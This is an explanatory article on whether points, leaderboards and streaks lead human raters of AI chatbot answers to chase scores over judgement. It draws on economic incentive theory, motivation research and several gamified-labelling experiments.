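# Points, leaderboards and streaks in rater pools: do raters chase the score or give their judgement?

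## What raters are asked for and what points count

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and many thousands of these marks shape what the chatbot later writes. A person who labels, ranks or scores items for someone else's use is called a rater, or annotator, and all of a project's raters make up its rater pool. Some raters are paid by the hour or by the item, and others volunteer. Because the work is repetitive, some projects add a score, such as points for each item, a public ranking, a badge or a count of days worked in a row. The organisers hope the score will encourage raters to keep working and to take care. But raters may also chase the score, and what raises it may differ from the judgement the project wants.

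### From a click to a trained model

A language model first trains on an enormous amount of text by predicting what comes next, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. A later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), addresses this. In reinforcement learning, the system produces something, receives a number, and changes so as to receive higher numbers in future. For a chess program, the number can come from winning. Nobody can write a formula for a good condolence letter, so developers base the number on human choices instead. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

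A rater might see a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and two poems written in response, A and B. The rater compares them on a scale, often with five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points and no tie, which forced raters to choose. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. A rater who weighs the poems for five minutes therefore leaves the same record as one who picks the same winner after two seconds.

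That record goes to a reward model, a second AI model that reads a request and an answer and produces one number. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's numbers for the two poems, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the reward model gives two poems equal numbers, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A poem whose number is one higher has a 73% chance, and one whose number is two higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model receives only the winners and losers, without the raters' reasons, so if raters tend to pick the longer poem for any reason, the model will tend to give longer poems higher numbers.

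In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. People read almost none of these answers, so the raters' habits, good and bad, carry over through the reward model to requests that no rater saw.

Developers repeat this loop because comparisons are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. According to Lambert, a typical smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and has weekly deliveries over six weeks, and quality problems force the buyer to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

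### Where people still rate in 2026

AI models now do much of this work. In AI feedback, a model receives the request, the two answers and often some written principles, and picks the better answer. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The obvious attraction is the lower price. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

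AI has replaced human work unevenly across training and evaluation. AI-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that a model imitates early in its training. Academic studies find that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback for comparing answers, but the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges score answers in bulk, and developers need human labels to check the judges' scores. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human choices are noisy but not very biased, while AI choices are consistent but systematically biased. Nobody outside the labs knows the exact mix of human and AI data used for the latest models.

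The labs' disclosures fit this picture. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists text generated by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with possible user feedback. It also uses another Claude model to grade its test of political even-handedness. But Anthropic still uses human workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares AI companies' published policies, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 as saying that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

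Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the other end of the pay scale are members of the public. Arena, a website where visitors vote between pairs of AI answers, has built a business on these votes with revenue of about $100 million a year. *The State of HUMAINE*, a comparison run by the online study recruiter Prolific, covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States.

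Lambert also cites recent studies in which the best results came from sending most comparisons to an AI and the hard ones to humans. If labs do this, the judgements left to people will be the hardest to check.

### What a score can count

Gamification means using game elements in work that is not a game. *Quest for quality* (Krohmann, Rank and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 papers on gamified systems for labelling AI training data. According to the review, these systems use game elements because labelling is tedious, raters rarely hear whether they did it well, and bored people make careless mistakes.

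These elements are familiar from phone apps. Points add up to a running total, and raters reach a new level at set totals. A badge marks a particular achievement, such as rating a hundredth item. A streak counts consecutive days or tasks and resets to zero after a miss. A leaderboard publicly ranks raters by score.

All of these display a score. The score comes from a scoring rule, which turns a rater's actions into points, rank or pay. Two projects with identical leaderboards can have different scoring rules and so reward quite different behaviour. Most scoring rules count one of five things.

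| What the rule counts | Usual form | What the organiser needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Items completed | A point per item, badges for totals | That the rater submitted something |
| Days active | A streak | When the rater submitted something |
| Rank | A place on a leaderboard, a prize for the top | Every rater's score under some other rule |
| Agreement with peers | Points for matching other raters | Other raters' answers to the same item |
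| Match with known answers | Points for hits, sometimes deductions for misses | The right answer |

Points for the number of items rated or days worked don't depend on the rater's judgement, so a rater who gets everything wrong earns as many as one who gets everything right. A rank has the same strengths and faults as the total it is based on. Points for agreeing with other raters or matching known answers do depend on what the rater said, but they require more from the organiser, who has to pay several people to rate the same item or settle some answers in advance. Items with answers settled in advance are called gold questions. The organiser mixes them in with ordinary items, and raters are not supposed to be able to tell them apart.

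Points for correct answers were by far the most common way to steer raters directly in the systems that Krohmann and colleagues reviewed. Some systems also deducted points for wrong answers, which discouraged cheating but could drive people away, especially beginners.

A "known" answer may be somebody's opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time. OpenAI openly described the model as aligned to the researchers' preferences. Agreement with the researchers is a reasonable thing to score for that purpose, but a poor one for a project meant to find out what the raters themselves think.

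### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming means trying to raise one's score in ways that don't improve one's judgement and may make it worse. People use the word for at least three behaviours, and a remedy for one may not affect the others.

One way raters chase the score is by hurrying. When each item earns points, a rater who spends half as long on each one scores twice as much in the same time. Raters who hurry still read the answers and form a view, but they read less and decide sooner, so their judgements are less reliable.

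Raters can also chase the score by shifting effort to whatever earns points, though they may work as hard as ever. If each item earns a point, a rater might pick out the short conversations and skip the long ones. If points depend on agreement, the rater might choose the poem they expect most people to like and set their own opinion aside. Economists treat this as a problem of dividing limited effort among tasks when only some of them are rewarded. The behaviour is hard to spot or object to because no single answer need be careless or dishonest.

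The third is fabrication, in which the rater makes no judgement at all and instead runs a script, clicks at random, or always chooses the answer on the left. Only this one plainly counts as cheating. An organiser can ban people for it, but bans will not make rushed raters slow down or bring raters back to the long conversations.

All three fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a volunteer project keeps a private tally of items completed. The tally is probably a fair guide to who cares about the project, because keen volunteers do more. If the organisers then publish it and give the leader a prize, keen volunteers will still do more, but so will anyone who wants the prize and has found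 a quick way to click. The organisers can no longer use the tally to tell the two groups apart.

The law describes a tendency but does not quantify it. How far a score drifts from its goal depends on how much easier the shortcut is than the honest work and how badly the raters want the points. Some of the systems in the review by Krohmann and colleagues raised both the number of labels and their quality, so a leaderboard alone does not show that the ratings are bad.

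Goodhart's law can apply at several stages of RLHF. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the model to predict choices but want a better chatbot. Scoring the raters adds another proxy at the start of the chain, between the opinion a rater holds and the choice they record.

### When there is no answer key

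Code can check whether a sum is right or whether a reply is all in lower case, as the user asked. Developers need raters for comparisons that code can't settle, such as which explanation is clearer or which poem is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it wordy. The judgement can also vary with the rater's fatigue, the wording of the instructions and the design of the screen.

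This weakens every check on gaming. Gold questions still work where one answer is plainly worse, but a rater can pass those and answer at random when the choice is close. An organiser also can't easily predict what an honest rater would have said. Prolific tried to predict raters' picks from the length, structure and tone of each conversation, along with quality scores from AI judges, and was right only about 66% of the time. Having an AI judge read both answers side by side changed this by about one percentage point. Prolific does not know whether the remainder is noise or real judgement that its methods miss.

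Fabricators are harder to catch by comparing raters' answers with a prediction than by using gold questions. If honest raters match the prediction 66% of the time and coin-tossers 50%, telling them apart with roughly a one-in-twenty chance of error either way takes about a hundred comparisons per rater. Eight gold questions would be enough if honest raters get them right 95% of the time. A fabricator with access to a similar predictor could also submit its guesses, and would then look better than any honest rater.

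Raters can also look unreliable without gaming anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the public PRISM dataset for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

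The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the text was identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, the survey-research term for answers people give when they have no opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the rater had formed on the spot and could easily have formed differently. The classification rests on their own reading of the content, and because they chose only inconsistent cases, it does not show how common non-attitudes are in ratings generally. They considered the simpler explanation that raters were not paying attention, but argued that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They suspected inattention in one case, where a rater gave 1 and then 47 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.

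A rater's consistency is therefore weak evidence of whether they are gaming the points or giving their judgement. An erratic rater may still be judging the answers, while one who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

Designers have partly worked around the lack of an answer key. One game in the review by Krohmann and colleagues immediately gave raters a few points and a digital egg, which hatched into more points once later ratings made it possible to assess the label. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method for anonymous members of the public, for whom gold questions and contracts are impractical. Each user sees one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and a preference for the stronger model's answer is treated as a sign of care. This works on average, but it marks careful users down whenever the weaker model writes the better answer.

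## How a score can redirect effort

Raters who hurry for points put less effort into a part of the job that the points don't measure. Economists have worked out when a reward will have this effect. Psychologists also worry that people who work for points may lose interest in the work itself.

### Rewarding one part of a job

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In the simplest theory, the agent has one task, and a bigger reward brings more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure. In their leading example, teaching, schools can test basic skills but have no good test of curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect them. One geography teacher in South Carolina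 went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test.

Rating is a similar job, because a project can count a rater's items exactly but can't see the care behind them.

In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ). This effort costs the agent C(t), in tiredness and lost time, and brings the principal a benefit B(t). The principal sees only the measurements x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what the effort shows on average and ε is random error with variances and covariances Σ. The agent receives a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each measurement. The whole arrangement is worth this much to the agent:

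CE = αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

CE stands for certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the agent would find just as good. The first term is the sum of each rate times its expected measurement, and adding the second term gives the expected pay. The formula subtracts the cost of the work and a penalty for uncertain pay, which grows with the agent's dislike of risk, r. Points fit the same formula if α stands for what a point is worth to the rater, in pride or prizes.

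The agent picks the efforts that make CE as large as possible. If each measurement is simply effort plus error, the agent keeps adding effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Here Cᵢ is the cost of a little more effort on task i. Now let t₁ be the effort a rater puts into volume and t₂ the effort put into care. The project rewards volume at the rate α₁ and can't reward care at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate for the two parties together is

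α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more volume and a little more care. C₁₂ measures how much harder extra care becomes as volume rises, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort becomes harder as the rater does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the rater gives up for each extra unit of volume, so the numerator is the value of the extra volume minus the value of the lost care. The denominator lowers the rate when the measurement is noisy, where σ₁² is the variance of the noise. A count of items has no noise, so the denominator is then 1.

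Suppose an extra unit of volume is worth $1 to the project, an extra unit of care is worth $2, and the rater gives up half a unit of care for each extra unit of volume. The project then gains $1 from the volume and loses $1 from the reduced care, so the best reward for volume is zero, even though the count is perfectly accurate. If care were worth $3, the formula would give a negative rate, meaning the project should pay raters to slow down.

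If the agent finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, any reward for volume leads them to put all their effort into volume. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

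A fixed wage works here only because the model assumes that people like working up to a point and will do that much without a bonus. Since neither part of the job earns a bonus, the builder has no reason to favour one and divides the time as the homeowner asks. The same reasoning favours plain hourly pay for raters who would take reasonable care anyway, but it doesn't apply to raters who would do nothing without points.

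### When the parts don't compete

A reward for volume reduces care only if C₁₂ is positive, which means that more of one kind of effort makes the other harder. If C₁₂ is zero, the reward does not affect care, and if it is negative, the reward increases both. C₁₂ might be negative for beginners, who learn the guidelines by rating many items and then find careful judgement easier.

An employer can also measure and reward the part of the job that workers neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories paying by the piece often watch quality closely. Another remedy is to give the easily measured parts of the job to one person and the rest to another. A rating project could give points to one group for removing broken or duplicate conversations and pay another group by the hour to compare the answers. But it can't split the comparison itself, because whoever chooses the better answer has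 to read the answers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to how firms pay people as evidence for the model, rather than testing it with an experiment. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much a given reward shifts anyone's effort.

### An hour of careful or hasty rating

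A made-up example shows how much a project could lose. A careful rater takes 90 seconds over each comparison and is right 85% of the time, while a hasty one takes 15 seconds and is right 55% of the time. A choice is right if the rater would also make it with unlimited time. Each comparison earns one point.

To compare the two raters fairly, the project needs a measure that counts both the number of choices and their reliability. Information theory provides one, the bit. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question supplies one bit, and a coin toss supplies none. If either poem is equally likely to be the better one and the rater is right with probability p, each choice supplies

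I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 − 0.199 − 0.411 = 0.390 bits for the careful rater and 1 − 0.4744 − 0.5184 = 0.0072 bits for the hasty rater. Multiplying each by the number of comparisons that rater makes in an hour gives the totals.

| | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in an hour | 3,600 ÷ 90 = 40 | 3,600 ÷ 15 = 240 |
| Points in an hour | 40 | 240 |
| Bits per comparison | 0.390 | 0.0072 |
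| Bits in an hour | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The hasty rater earns six times as many points as the careful one but supplies about a ninth of the information. To make up for this by collecting more hasty votes, a project would need about 107 of them on the same pair of poems before the majority was right 85% of the time. Those votes would take nearly 27 minutes of work, while one careful rater reaches the same accuracy in a minute and a half.

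The outcome depends heavily on how much accuracy the rater loses by hurrying. If the hasty rater were right 65% of the time, they would supply 15.8 bits an hour, slightly more than the careful rater. Haste may therefore do little harm where one answer is obviously better, and a lot where the choice is close. The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If hurried raters all lean towards the longer answer, more votes won't cancel the error. Penalties and hidden checks can also change which pace earns more.

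### Rewards and interest in the task

In the economic model, the rater's tastes are fixed, so points change where the effort goes but not how much the rater enjoys the work. Many psychologists think rewards can change the enjoyment too.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is the best-known account of how rewards affect motivation. It distinguishes intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, from extrinsic motivation, doing it to get something else. *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context* explains that intrinsic motivation depends on two needs, autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and competence (the sense of being good at something). A reward that feels like pressure weakens autonomy, but one that tells people they are doing well can strengthen their sense of competence.

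The same points could pressure raters or give them feedback on their skill. A rater who sees "12 more today or you lose your rank" may feel pushed. A rater learns something about their skill from seeing that their last ten choices agreed with a careful expert's, but very little from a bare count of items.

The early experiments rewarded people for something they already liked doing, then took the reward away. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes two of them. One used puzzles and headline writing for a student newspaper, and the other used drawing, with the nursery school children who had shown the most interest in it. In both, people who had received a reward did less of the activity afterwards than people who had never received one. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

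Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Their main measure was how much people did the task when they were free to do something else. Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for performing well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about two-thirds of the unrewarded group. Rewards for taking part and for finishing also lowered people's ratings of how interesting the task was, but by less (0.15 and 0.17). Positive feedback increased free-choice activity.

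A point per item is most like a reward for finishing, and a streak is like a reward for taking part. Points for matching a known answer are closer to a reward for performance, which had the smallest of the three negative effects.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the earlier experiments and concluded that rewards undermine interest only slightly, and that the effect matters little for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Cameron's side replied that rewards for dull tasks raise later interest, and that rewards do harm when the task is interesting and the reward is tangible, promised in advance and only loosely linked to how well people perform. In their view, rewards closely linked to performance do no harm and may help.

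Both sides find that a promised prize can reduce interest in an enjoyable task and that praise can increase it. They disagree mainly about rewards for good performance. Much rating work is tedious, so many paid raters may have little interest to lose. The risk is greater for volunteers who joined because they like comparing answers.

Applying these findings to raters takes some guesswork. Most of the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with children. Points may also be too small a reward to have the effect. *Gamification Considered Harmful?* describes an image-tagging experiment in which points raised output without changing reported interest. One reader commented that, under the theory, harm comes from tangible rewards or pressure, and the points involved neither.

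### Does lost interest make the work worse?

Most undermining experiments measure what people do after the reward stops. People who run rating projects also need to know how well raters work while they can still earn the reward.

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples covering 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. They estimated how strongly incentives and intrinsic motivation, considered together, predicted performance. For the quantity of work, incentives had a weight of 0.33 and intrinsic motivation 0.24. For quality, the weights were 0.06 and 0.35. If rating follows this pattern, points will produce more ratings, but how carefully raters work will depend mostly on whether they find the work interesting.

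The large sample makes this pattern look more certain than it is. Cerasoli and colleagues accept that interest may improve the work, but also that people may come to enjoy what they do well. They also took their figures for incentives from *Are financial incentives related to performance?* (Jenkins, Mitra and colleagues, 1998), an older review of 39 studies, so the two reviews are not independent evidence on incentives. The older review found a correlation of 0.34 between pay incentives and the quantity of work, but no reliable link with quality. Condly et al. (2003) express the same results as a 12% gain in quantity and a 3% gain in quality.

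By contrast, *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) pooled 116 studies of individual incentives and found a larger effect on quality (0.39 standard deviations) than on quantity (0.28). Incentives had a smaller effect on less complex tasks.

The effect on quantity is also open to doubt. Researchers and journals tend to favour clear, positive results, which makes the average of published studies too high. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. After the correction, the effect of money on performance was roughly zero in field experiments and small in laboratory experiments, with a partial correlation of 0.07. Whether a study measured quantity or quality made surprisingly little difference. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the earlier psychology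 reviews of pay and performance had made such a correction.

They suggest that people may attend to the reward instead of the work, so rewards could distract them even from a dull task. But the studies they pooled ranged from school grades to blood donation, and an average across them can hide a strong effect in a job where people can easily work faster by taking less care.

A field test by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, found only limited support for the idea that pay makes people lose interest in enjoyable work. Output, productivity and resignations fitted standard economic theory better, but there were tentative signs that quality suffers when people don't get the pay they expected. Projects that give points and later withdraw them could face a similar problem.

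### What each account predicts for raters

Some psychologists think rewards and interest add together, because a reward makes a task more worthwhile and can make people feel more capable. The table compares their predictions with those of the economic model and self-determination theory for a project that introduces a point per item.

| Account | Items rated | Care per item | After the points stop |
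|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask model, volume and care compete | More | Less | Both return to earlier levels |
| Multitask model, volume makes care easier | More | More | Both return to earlier levels |
| Rewards add to interest | More | The same or more | No lasting harm |
| Self-determination theory, points feel like control | More while the points matter | Less | Less work and care than before |
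| Self-determination theory, points show competence | More | More | Interest lasts |

To tell which account is right, an organiser has to measure care as well as the number of items rated, because all the accounts allow for a rise in that number. It is better to keep measuring care after removing the points. Care should then recover if raters had only moved their effort from care to volume, but stay low if they had lost interest in the work.

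## Points for each item completed

Several research teams have tested the simplest scoring rule, one point per item, by adding it to labelling tasks and checking the labels. Few of them changed only the points, so the results depend heavily on which conditions each team compared.

### A hundred points per tag

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) ran one of the cleanest tests in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*. They emailed people on a university's list of study volunteers, and 273 took part. Each person saw 15 abstract paintings for five seconds each and typed words, or tags, to describe their moods. The only payment was a chance to win one of five $50 vouchers.

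The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the task. The plain version had no game elements. In the points version, each tag earned 100 points and a running total appeared on the screen. The third version added levels to the points, and the fourth added a leaderboard to the points instead. The points couldn't buy anything, and people earned them for every tag, whether or not it suited the painting.

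To measure quality, two evaluators scored how well each tag matched the painting's mood, from 1 (it didn't) to 3 (it did). The averages below combine the subgroups that Mekler and colleagues list separately.

| Version | People | Tags per person | Average fit (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 54.3 | 1.44 |
| Points | 75 | 64.4 | 1.39 |
| Points and levels | 65 | 73.1 | 1.44 |
| Points and leaderboard | 65 | 75.6 | 1.42 |

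People who received only points wrote about 19% more tags than people without points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Levels and the leaderboard raised the count further. Differences in how well the tags fit were small enough to be chance. So the points brought in more tags of about the same quality, which counts against the prediction that people take less care when they produce more.

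The quality result is weaker than it looks. The researchers removed nonsense words before the evaluators started, so gibberish typed for points could not have lowered the quality score. Fit was also poor in every group, so it had little room to fall. With about 70 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the effect of points on fit could be anywhere from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.02. The average tag in the plain version scored only 0.44 above the minimum, so a drop of 0.13 would matter.

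People also had no reason to hurry, because everyone tagged the same 15 paintings and could get more points only by thinking of more words. But a rater who earns a point per comparison can score more by thinking less about each one and completing more of them.

People who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones, with a correlation of −0.38, but this was true in the plain version too. Perhaps some people list every word that comes to mind while others pick one or two. Mekler and colleagues note that their data can't show whether writing more tags caused the lower quality.

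### Points and a purpose

*Disassembling Gamification* (Mekler, Tuch and colleagues, 2013), an earlier experiment by the same team, tested points alongside a reason to do the work well. The 172 participants again tagged 15 abstract paintings. The researchers told some of them that the tags would help computers sort images by mood and so advance science, and gave the others no such reason. Within each group, some people earned 100 points per tag and some earned none.

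Points increased the number of tags, but the explanation did not. To check quality, the researchers looked up every tag in a German dictionary of 1.3 million entries. About 93% of the tags were sensible words without the explanation and about 94% with it, and points made no difference to this share. This partly answers the worry about gibberish, because people who earned points typed no more of it than anyone else, but a dictionary check can't show whether a tag describes the painting well.

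The researchers also counted words about emotion, which the instructions asked for. The explanation raised that count, and people who had both the explanation and the points did best and spent the longest on each tag. The quality tests appear to treat thousands of tags as independent, although each person wrote dozens, so the one-point gain in sensible words is less certain than the published figures suggest.

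In the 2017 experiment, all participants were told that their tags would help improve image sorting. This may partly explain why points did not change tag quality, since participants already had a reason to care about it.

Paid workers seem to respond to a purpose in much the same way. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) observe that higher pay generally makes workers more willing to accept a task or quicker to do it. Mekler and colleagues report that in Rogstadius and colleagues' own experiment, telling workers the task would help a non-profit organisation raised the quality of the work but not the quantity.

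### Turning a paid task into a game

Crowdworkers do small online tasks for a few cents each, and time is worth more to them than to volunteers in a single study. In *Quality through Flow and Immersion*, Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues (2012) turned a common crowdworking task, judging whether a web page is relevant to a search topic, into a game. In the ordinary version, workers saw the page and the topic and earned 2 cents per judgement. In the game, a keyword from the page slid down the screen, and the player steered it into one of four buckets, three labelled with topics and one with "other". The keywords fell faster after every ten, and the game ended after fifty. Players earned 2 cents for the first ten and nothing for the rest.

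The game shows how accuracy changes when people have to judge faster and faster. It doesn't test a point per item, because players earned points for agreeing with each other. The researchers checked the answers against those of official assessors at NIST, the American standards institute. In the first round of ten, players' votes were right 72% of the time, about the same as the 73% for the ordinary task. Accuracy then fell to 67%, 62%, 60% and 54%.

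By the formula used earlier for careful and hasty raters, a vote that is right 72% of the time supplies about thirty times as much information as one that is right 54% of the time. Speed may not be the only cause of the decline, because players in the last round had also been playing for longer and had chosen to stay. But an earlier version of the game also suggests that speed makes judgements worse. It had no last round, and players concentrated on surviving as the keywords fell ever faster. Eickhoff and colleagues came to doubt the judgements from those later rounds and capped the game at five rounds.

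Even so, the game made efficient use of players' time. Across all rounds a single vote was right only 65% of the time, but it took 5 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for an ordinary judgement. If relevant and irrelevant pages were equally common and the players' mistakes were independent, the game produced about three times as much information per hour of work as ordinary judging. Each pair of page and topic received 32 votes on average. When the researchers pooled these votes, giving less weight to those from the faster rounds, the result matched the official answer 82% of the time. The paper bases its claim of higher quality on this figure, which reflects the number of votes as well as the care players took.

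Players supplied about 84% of the labels without pay, and their effective wage was 18 cents an hour, compared with $1.80 for the ordinary task. Eickhoff and colleagues also found fewer suspected cheats in the game (2.3% of submissions, compared with 13.5%). But they identified cheats mainly by how often a person disagreed with the majority, and players earned points for agreeing with each other, so they had a direct reason to pass that test.

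### Labelling images for points and pay

Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues (2015) built Wordsmith, a game for labelling photographs, which they describe in *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*. Players moved up levels and earned badges according to how many images they tagged. They also got bonus points when their words matched tags the researchers already had for the image, so the scoring rewarded volume and, to some extent, correctness.

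In the first experiment, crowdworkers earned 2 cents for giving one image two keywords, either on an ordinary form or in the game. The 423 players tagged 32 images each and supplied 41,206 keywords, while the 600 people on the ordinary form supplied 1,200. The ordinary form stopped after one image, so the comparison can't show how much of the players' extra work came from the points and how much from letting people continue.

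Quality also looked better in the game. Players' keywords overlapped more with the known tags (53% against 43%), and players agreed with one another far more often than workers on the ordinary form did. But about 68 players labelled each image, compared with three people on the ordinary form, and Feyisetan and colleagues note that both measures tend to fall when fewer people see the same image.

The second experiment made the comparison somewhat fairer. Workers now earned 10 cents for tagging 11 images from a much larger set, so each image in the game had only six to eight players. Overlap with the known tags was 48% for the ordinary form and 41% to 47% for the three versions of the game. Agreement was still higher in the game, at about 10% compared with 6% for the form. Together, the two experiments give no clear sign that the game made people either more accurate or much less accurate.

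### What Qrowdsmith compared

A later project, *Qrowdsmith* (Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues, 2023), did let ordinary workers continue. Crowdworkers counted things such as cars, bicycles and people in street photographs. The platform gave them one point per photograph, along with levels, badges and a scoreboard, and the researchers could switch all of these off. They ran eight versions of the task with 100 workers each.

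The two plainest versions had no game elements, and nearly all workers kept going without pay after the required photographs. Those required to do only one photograph did an average of 17 more unpaid, perhaps because the task continued until they clicked a button to leave. Much of the unpaid work in Wordsmith might also have happened without a game.

Switching on the game elements raised the number of photographs workers completed voluntarily by about 10%, from 1,682 to 1,849 in the groups with one required photograph and from 1,023 to 1,132 in those with eleven. But the typical worker did slightly less, and the increase came from a few people who got hooked and did a great deal.

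The abstract nevertheless concludes that game rewards harmed both the quantity and the quality of the work. That conclusion comes from the other four versions, which offered workers a reward for doing 11 more photographs when they clicked the button to leave. Depending on the version, the reward was 50p, 11 points, a special badge, or the power to see another worker's answers. Every worker in these groups already had the ordinary game elements.

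| Reward for 11 more photographs | Workers who got the offer | Did at least one more | Finished all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 96 | 43 | 34 |
| 11 points | 95 | 30 | 17 |
| Special badge | 93 | 24 | 16 |
| Seeing another worker's answers | 91 | 14 | 7 |

Maddalena and colleagues found that workers who could earn points were less accurate on the 303 voluntary photographs they did after the offer than on the 1,014 they had done before it. But the offer reached people only once they had decided to stop, when they were probably tired or bored. No group received a plain request to stay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of continuing after wanting to leave. The researchers acknowledge that something else, such as time spent on the task, could explain the drop.

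The difference is smaller when whole groups are compared. A hundred workers, each required to do eleven photographs, completed 2,123 in total without game elements, 2,232 with game elements, and 2,417 with both game elements and the offer of points.

The quality measure also penalised wrong counts lightly. Each count scored up to 1, with less taken off for a near miss, so counting seven cars where there were nine scored 0.71. Someone who typed 2 every time without looking would still score at least 0.55 whenever the true number was five or lower. All eight groups averaged about 0.7, but because honest and made-up counts could get such similar scores, a group could contain quite a lot of gaming without standing out.

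### Points compared with money

The Qrowdsmith offers suggest that money is a stronger incentive than points. Twice as many people finished the extra photographs for 50p as for 11 points. The 50p group also worked faster, and their accuracy fell the most of the four groups. People could earn either reward without counting correctly, so they had more reason to rush for the one they wanted more. But different people may have accepted each offer, so the comparison of accuracy is less reliable than the comparison of how many people finished.

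Feyisetan and colleagues made similar offers to Wordsmith players who tried to leave, and in one version they picked the reward at random. An extra 5 cents persuaded players to tag at least one more image on 16 of 48 occasions, a badge on 11 of 33, and the power to see other players' tags on 23 of 62. Money worked no better than the other rewards, possibly because 5 cents is so little. The bonus in Qrowdsmith was 50p, as much as the pay for the whole task.

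The clearest comparison is a laboratory experiment with 362 students at the University of East Anglia, reported in *An Experimental Test of Gaming Incentives* (Banuri, Danková and Keefer, 2024). The students used a code to turn numbers into five-letter words. After one compulsory two-minute round, they could stop or do up to 13 more. Most groups received a flat £4 whatever they did, and the researchers added different game elements to see who would continue.

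| Pay | Game elements | Average extra rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat £4 | None | 0.88 |
| Flat £4 | Points | 1.12 |
| Flat £4 | Points, badges, leaderboard and a story | 1.90 |
| 3.6p per correct word | None | 10.45 |
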